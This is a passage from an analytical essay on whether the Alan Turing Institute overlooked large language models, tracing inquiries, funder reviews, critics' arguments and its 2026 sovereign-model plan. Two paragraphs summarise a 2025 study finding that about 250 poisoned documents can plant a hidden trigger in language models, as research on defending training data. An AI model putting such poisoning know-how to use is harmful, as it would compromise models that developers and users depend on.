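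The Alan Turing Institute's written evidence to the same inquiry that September was a much better reply. It drew on several of the institute's researchers and answered the committee's questions in detail. They wanted AI companies to voluntarily share information with the government, including how much computing a model's training had used and how it had scored in tests. They suggested that officials track large purchases of graphics processors as a sign of who was about to train a large model. They also wanted regulators to stay in charge of their own sectors, with stronger central support. Florian Ostmann, the Turing's head of AI governance, defended this position at the committee's second session on 17 October. He argued that existing regulators are often best placed to deal with the risks of LLMs because those risks vary so much by use, for example between writing poetry and recommending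 medical treatment.

This is useful policy work. It shows that by autumn 2023 the Turing could put together a well-informed view of LLMs, and it is a far better answer to the complaint about advice than Smith's list. It offers less on research, because the Turing paper its summary relies on is itself a policy study of ways to reduce AI risk, written with another think tank.

One passage reads almost like a reply to the Taskforce. The researchers wrote that most specialist expertise outside industry was in universities "rather than in government", so companies should share their data with academics, who could work out where the technology was heading. They also suggested giving academics early access to the most powerful models. Three leading companies had promised the government such access in June. Hogarth was meanwhile persuading academics to leave their universities and join him.

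### "Hindsight is a wonderful thing"

The institute's most senior researchers also argued that it was unfair to single out the Turing, because LLMs had taken the whole world by surprise. Mike Wooldridge, its director of foundational AI research, said in 2023 that "hindsight is a wonderful thing." Both the argument and the quotation come from the essay on Muffett's blog.

This argument has some merit. Silver, whose organisation had been running AI programmes for five or six years, said "everybody" had been surprised by ChatGPT. Hall told the peers that even Google, which had invented the transformer, had not seen OpenAI coming. But people were surprised mainly by how well the product worked and how fast the public took to it. The models themselves were already publicly known. Chalmers points out that British national newspapers covered OpenAI's decision in 2019 not to release GPT-2 at first,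 and that the *State of AI Report* discussed language models the same year. Hogarth was one of that report's two authors, so the government had given the job to someone who had been writing about these systems for four years.

The Turing's own witnesses also undermined the defence, made by others, that nobody could have foreseen the rise of LLMs. According to the Alan Turing Institute's evidence, LLMs had interested AI researchers "for years prior to ChatGPT's launch", and the release of GPT-2 was among the turning points in the spread of open models. Innes told the Lords much the same. Hall went further, saying "It is not the case that we did not see it coming" and recalling that the AI Council and the Turing had both raised LLMs with the government. These accounts can be reconciled with the defence only if British researchers knew about the models but underestimated them, which is probably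 what happened.

Hall's account calls for some caution, because she had been on the council and gave no date for the Turing's warning. The council wrote to the science minister only in December 2022, according to a Cambridge research group's page, *AI Council*. But Lawrence said he had first tried to advise on the subject "way back" in September, apparently September 2022, and Maths4DL's notice shows that the Turing had planned its symposium for that December. This suggests that activity began a few months before ChatGPT's release, when the technology had already been in the newspapers for more than three years.

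Was it reasonable in 2019 or 2020 to doubt that these models would amount to much? Plenty of good scientists did, and behind the doubt lay a real disagreement about scale. In 2023 Wooldridge was still playing down AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as a product of scale, and describing LLMs as "prompt completion", the same thing a mobile phone does. As an account of the mechanism that is fair enough. Hogarth started from the opposite view. He cited "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which holds that in the long run what counts in AI is making use of more computing power. The computing available to a single model, Hogarth said, had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade. If Sutton is right, then to call a result a product of scale is no criticism of it. (Wooldridge took up his post only in 2022, so he bears little of the blame for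 the years before.)

The institute could have prepared for either outcome without settling that argument. A small team following the largest models from 2019 or 2020 would have cost little and left it better prepared if the sceptics were wrong. Because LLMs surprised most people, the institute can be excused for not committing all its work to them. But that surprise is a poor excuse for having so little under way until late 2022, and it can't explain the strategy, which was published afterwards.

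## How the charge fared from 2024 to December 2026

EPSRC, the Turing's main funder, was already reviewing the institute while the critics were writing in 2023. It had appointed an independent panel, chaired by Nick Jennings, vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, which worked from May to December. The panel's report came out in 2024 and does not mention language models.

### The funder's review and the Action Plan

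In its report, published by EPSRC, the panel found "strong evidence" of high-quality and influential research. Its examples included Project Bluebird, whose AI system controlled a section of airspace in live trials, and Living with Machines, the history project that produced the 2021 language models of nineteenth-century text. The panel praised Living with Machines for bringing technologists and humanities scholars together, but did not mention the models.

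Most of the criticism was about management. Every board member had a veto, and the founding universities still dominated the board although they no longer paid towards core funding. The panel could not work out from the documents how the institute had used its core grant. It made further funding conditional on new governance, a clearer account of the strategy, an implementation plan and a five-year financial plan.

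Several government departments suggested to the panel that the institute could not always respond as fast as they needed, which is better evidence for the complaint about advice than one anonymous story from the pandemic. The panel also blamed EPSRC, which had paid the core grant one year at a time for a couple of years. The institute could not start multi-year programmes without serious financial risk, and a team to study or build large models would have been such a programme. EPSRC therefore shares some of the responsibility, though only for the last part of the period.

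The panel's praise doesn't settle whether the Turing had missed LLMs, because the assessment criteria did not cover particular technologies. The panel's members came from universities, the defence and transport ministries and a quantum technology group, and none came from an AI company. Their terms of reference included an invitation to look at similar institutes elsewhere, perhaps such as Mila, but they published no comparison with them.

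The government then announced £100 million for the Turing to work on problems in areas such as health, the environment and defence, according to Jack's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’*. The Taskforce had also started with £100 million.

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, came closer to making the charge in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). He recommended that ministers consider the Turing's "full potential" to "drive progress at the cutting edge". Alex Chalmers, in the essay that Muffett reposted, reads this as official code for the institute not doing its job. That reading is reasonable, since "full potential" implies that the institute had not reached it, but Clifford gave the Turing one sentence and did not diagnose a problem.

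Clifford's omissions of the Turing are more telling. He wanted the government to headhunt elite AI researchers for the AI Safety Institute, a new unit called UK Sovereign AI, or "other public AI labs", but he didn't name the Turing among them. He looked to companies for frontier work and hoped they would become "national champions".

### Why the institute missed the boom, according to Chalmers

Chalmers's essay, *How not to build an AI Institute*, is the fullest attempt to explain the failure. He had published it by 2 April 2025, when he added a correction. He argues that EPSRC wanted a data science institute but didn't want to run one long-term, so it gave that job to the universities. Fellows whose main jobs were elsewhere had little reason to build anything together. One former employee described them as "a set of sole traders", some of whom treated the institute as "a fancy coffee room".

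The universities also both funded the institute and received grants from it. Each had a liaison officer there whose real job, Chalmers writes, was to win as much grant money as possible for their university. In 2019 the five founders paid in £5 million and received £9.8 million in grants, while the newer members paid in £8 million and received less than £4 million. Chalmers calls the founders' gain a profit, which is a little unfair, because a university has to spend a grant on research. In total, the universities paid in £13 million and received less than £13.8 million, so much of the money was their own contributions returning to them. This was a problem for language models because the money returned as separate grants, while the AI Council thought LLMs needed people and money concentrated in one effort.

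From 2016 the institute did consultancy work with companies, forecasting demand for flights with British Airways, detecting telecoms fraud with Accenture and improving game recommendations for Samsung. Chalmers questions why a national institute was doing this work, though not its quality. He thinks public subsidy and cheap academic labour let the Turing undercut commercial rivals. A former employee said that pressure from the universities made it "go where the money is". Before ChatGPT, few British companies were probably paying for research on large language models, so an institute that followed its customers had little reason to work on them.

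The essay's intellectual explanation is that senior British academics did not believe in deep learning. Many saw DeepMind's work as a glossier version of 1980s neural networks and doubted that it would keep improving with scale. Some forecast an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding like earlier ones in the field.

Finally, Chalmers blames a lean towards ethics. A former employee described "a left-leaning middle management layer" that wanted to "narrate the public conversation", and others said that technical researchers had left in frustration. Chalmers thinks the Turing mostly restated familiar problems, such as the risks of facial recognition in policing, when it could have built tools to deal with them. He contrasts it with the Vector Institute in Toronto, which made an open-source tool that finds and corrects biased training data.

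This last explanation is the weakest. HateCheck was a technical tool for a social problem, and it exposed specific faults in commercial products. The EPSRC panel called the institute's guidance on AI for policymakers "a significant achievement". An interest in ethics also doesn't explain a lack of interest in language models. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 because of worries about misuse, which gave an institute preoccupied with responsible AI good reason to study the case.

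The structural explanation is stronger, and Chalmers offers a useful comparison within the institute. The defence and security programme, the least academic part of the Turing, has its own team and research agenda and works closely with the intelligence agencies. His sources respected it more than any other part of the institute, and a security researcher at Google DeepMind called its policy centre "the best bit of Turing". But the programme also had demanding customers who knew what they wanted, so its looser ties to the universities may not fully explain its success.

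Most of the essay's inside detail comes from people Chalmers doesn't name, and readers cannot tell how many there were or whether they had lost an argument or a job. He also made at least one important mistake when he criticised Mike Wooldridge for admitting in January 2025 that he hadn't heard of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Chalmers called this inexcusable for the national institute's most senior AI researcher, but Wooldridge had left the Turing the previous summer. Chalmers corrected the job title, blaming an out-of-date staff page, but kept the criticism.

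The record supports some of his account. The EPSRC panel confirmed the vetoes and the founders' dominance. *Ten years of Turing* (2025), a set of slides apparently by Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist who worked with the institute, calls the initial setup "daft" for being both exclusive and fragmented. The slides also include a reading list from the author's first year, compiled because "I knew nearly zero about AI", which fits the claim that the Turing's expertise lay elsewhere. But the author would have made the institute fully inclusive from its first day, which is nearly the opposite of the concentrated effort that LLMs seemed to need. He also complains of government interference with research.

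Different parts of Chalmers's explanation account for different failures. Part-time staff and scattered grants help to explain why the Turing never had a large team training models. But a few part-time academics could have followed the subject, so scepticism about deep learning better explains why the Turing lacked even a small group doing that.

### Innes and Hall

Jean Innes gave a gentler account that same spring, in a press interview partly reproduced in Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change*. She argued that the Turing had begun as a data science institute and now had to modernise because of huge advances in AI. This was a concession from Innes, who had told the Lords in 2023 that she did not accept the criticisms. She still defended the institute's "really great achievements", but she wanted "a much more focused agenda" and planned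 to close or hand over almost a quarter of its 101 projects.

Her history is accurate but covers only the institute's first two years. AI had been part of the Turing's remit since 2017, so by the time of the interview it had been an AI institute for most of its life. Her remedy also had little to do with language models. She chose to protect work in defence, the environment and health, the same three areas as in the 2023 strategy. Cutting projects dealt with the complaint that the institute did too many things, but did not settle whether it was doing the right ones.

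Wendy Hall defended British academic AI more combatively. According to Chalmers, who quotes her as an example of academics refusing to learn, she attacked a "tech bro takeover" and complained that ministers were overlooking the best university research. If the Turing did raise LLMs with the government, as she had told the Lords, the advice failed partly because ministers didn't listen. Her defence doesn't help the Turing much on research, because good research elsewhere in British universities doesn't show that the institute worked on language models.

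### The turn to defence

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Turing that defence and national security should form "a core" of its activities. The passage UKTN quoted in *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* is about strengthening ties with the security services and contains nothing about language models.

The Centre for British Progress, the think tank in that headline, did repeat the charge in a broader form. It accused the Turing of falling behind the global frontier of AI research and blamed the institute's spread of interests, from health to ethics. It also accused the institute of ignoring defence, which is hard to reconcile with partnerships with GCHQ, MI5 and the Ministry of Defence that even Chalmers admired. In August 2025, Chalmers repeated the narrower charge in UnHerd, writing that the Turing had been "slow to recognize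 the importance of large language models".

The old complaint had become one of several reasons for distrusting the institute, and the proposed focus on defence addressed a different problem. An institute could do a great deal for the armed forces without knowing much about LLMs. Packer reports in *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* that opponents of the change thought AI was valuable because it has so many uses, and that a national institute should work across them. But the Turing's work was already broad when it overlooked language models.

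### Language-model research after the criticism

By 2025 the institute was doing work on LLMs that would have been a good answer to its critics two years earlier. That October, researchers from Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Turing published a study of data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful documents into a model's training text. They found that about 250 of these documents could plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much text as the smallest.

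People had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison. The result matters to every company that trains models on text from the open web. A public institute can do this sort of research well, and the Turing worked on it alongside a leading AI developer and the government body that had taken over the testing of frontier models. With three organisations involved, it is hard to say how much credit belongs to the Turing.

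A Turing team had also produced small models of its own. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models*, published in August 2025, described a system that answers medical questions by finding relevant pages on the NHS website and then reasoning about them. The team wanted a system that organisations could run on their own computers, without sending private data to an outside company. On the medical questions, the system came close to the accuracy of much larger models.

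The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than training a model from scratch. They used worked examples of reasoning generated by larger models such as DeepSeek's R1. This was sensible engineering, and close to what the Tony Blair Institute had recommended when it proposed a national laboratory to adapt open models. But the Turing was still adapting models built elsewhere, as it had in 2020 with Google's much smaller BERT.

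### One midterm review or two

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national funding body that includes EPSRC, published the conclusions of another review around the start of April 2026. The panel found "clear evidence of scientific excellence" but judged strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. UKTN's headline, *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026), makes the verdict sound broader than it was.

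The panel wanted stronger governance and a single mission built around national resilience, security and defence. It also recommended "reinstating external scientific advice and scrutiny", which implies that the institute had let it lapse. UKRI's announcement doesn't mention language models, but this recommendation has the most bearing on the 2023 charge, because outside scientists are the most likely to tell an institute that it is missing something. A year before the announcement, Chalmers had counted 25 people on the Turing's three advisory boards, only one of whom worked for a frontier AI company.

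On 30 November 2026, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* reported that "a midterm review" had found the institute making "positive progress" towards value for money. This was probably a different assessment from the earlier review of the same name, since the verdicts came almost eight months apart and the later one was more positive. UKRI had also asked the Turing for a plan by September and promised to have it independently assessed, which fits with a report in late November.

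### The plan for sovereign language models

The new plan came from George Williamson, who became chief executive in 2026 after running the government unit that builds devices for British spies. In October he argued that Britain should not rely entirely on AI systems that it could not inspect and that others could switch off (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off, says Turing head*). In June, for example, the American government had temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models.

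Williamson accepted that the institute could not match the budgets of the big laboratories. He proposed smaller, nationally owned models that start-ups could use, and said Britain could be ambitious "without trying to copy what frontier labs are doing".

Two weeks later, on 23 October, the Alan Turing Institute advertised for someone to lead the work. The job, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, is permanent and pays £96,000 to £115,000 a year. The scientist would lead a team of researchers and engineers and oversee the whole process of making a model, including "medium-scale pre-training". Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The team would also work on distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, and on getting models to run on limited hardware.

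Being able to inspect the training text is a better reason for Britain to train its own models than fear of losing access to foreign ones. Washington cannot switch off an open model already stored on British computers, so that fear is a reason to keep good copies of existing models, and only in the longer run a reason to train new ones. A government that adapts someone else's model cannot check everything the model learned from, and the poisoning study showed that 250 bad documents can be enough to plant a trigger. Training at home would let the team choose and examine the text, though it would have to do so very carefully, because a British model trained on the open web could pick up such documents too.

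"Medium-scale" could mean many things, but small models now learn from far more text than they did in 2022. Meta's Llama 3, for example, came in a version with 8 billion parameters that had learned from about 15 trillion tokens. By the same rule as for EleutherAI's model, training it takes:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ calculations

That is twelve times the earlier figure. On the same assumptions about chips and prices, the computing would cost $4 million to $8 million, or roughly £3 million to £6 million, and newer chips would lower the cost. A core grant of £15 million a year could pay for one such model, but hardly for a new one every few months.

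Under the plan, the critics of 2023 would get much of what they wanted, though none of them proposed this arrangement. The AI Security Institute already does much of what Blair and Hague wanted from Sentinel, and now the Turing, which was supposed to give up AI, also plans to do interpretability research and independent evaluation. The EPSRC panel had insisted that the institute's work add to that of others rather than duplicate it, so the two bodies will need to agree on who does what.

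Goodson would recognise the idea of publicly funded models for people outside the big technology companies. But he wanted the technology to be open, while the institute's main argument is about national control. It lists contributions to open-source tools as "highly desirable" in a candidate, but has not promised to release the models.

Hiring a first-rate technical leader may be the hardest of Blair and Hague's conditions for success to meet. Clifford recommended that the government pay its own AI staff at least 75% of the private-sector rate. A salary of £115,000 is low by private-sector standards, though some good scientists will take less for interesting public work. The new leader will also have to help find the funding, data and computing power for the job.
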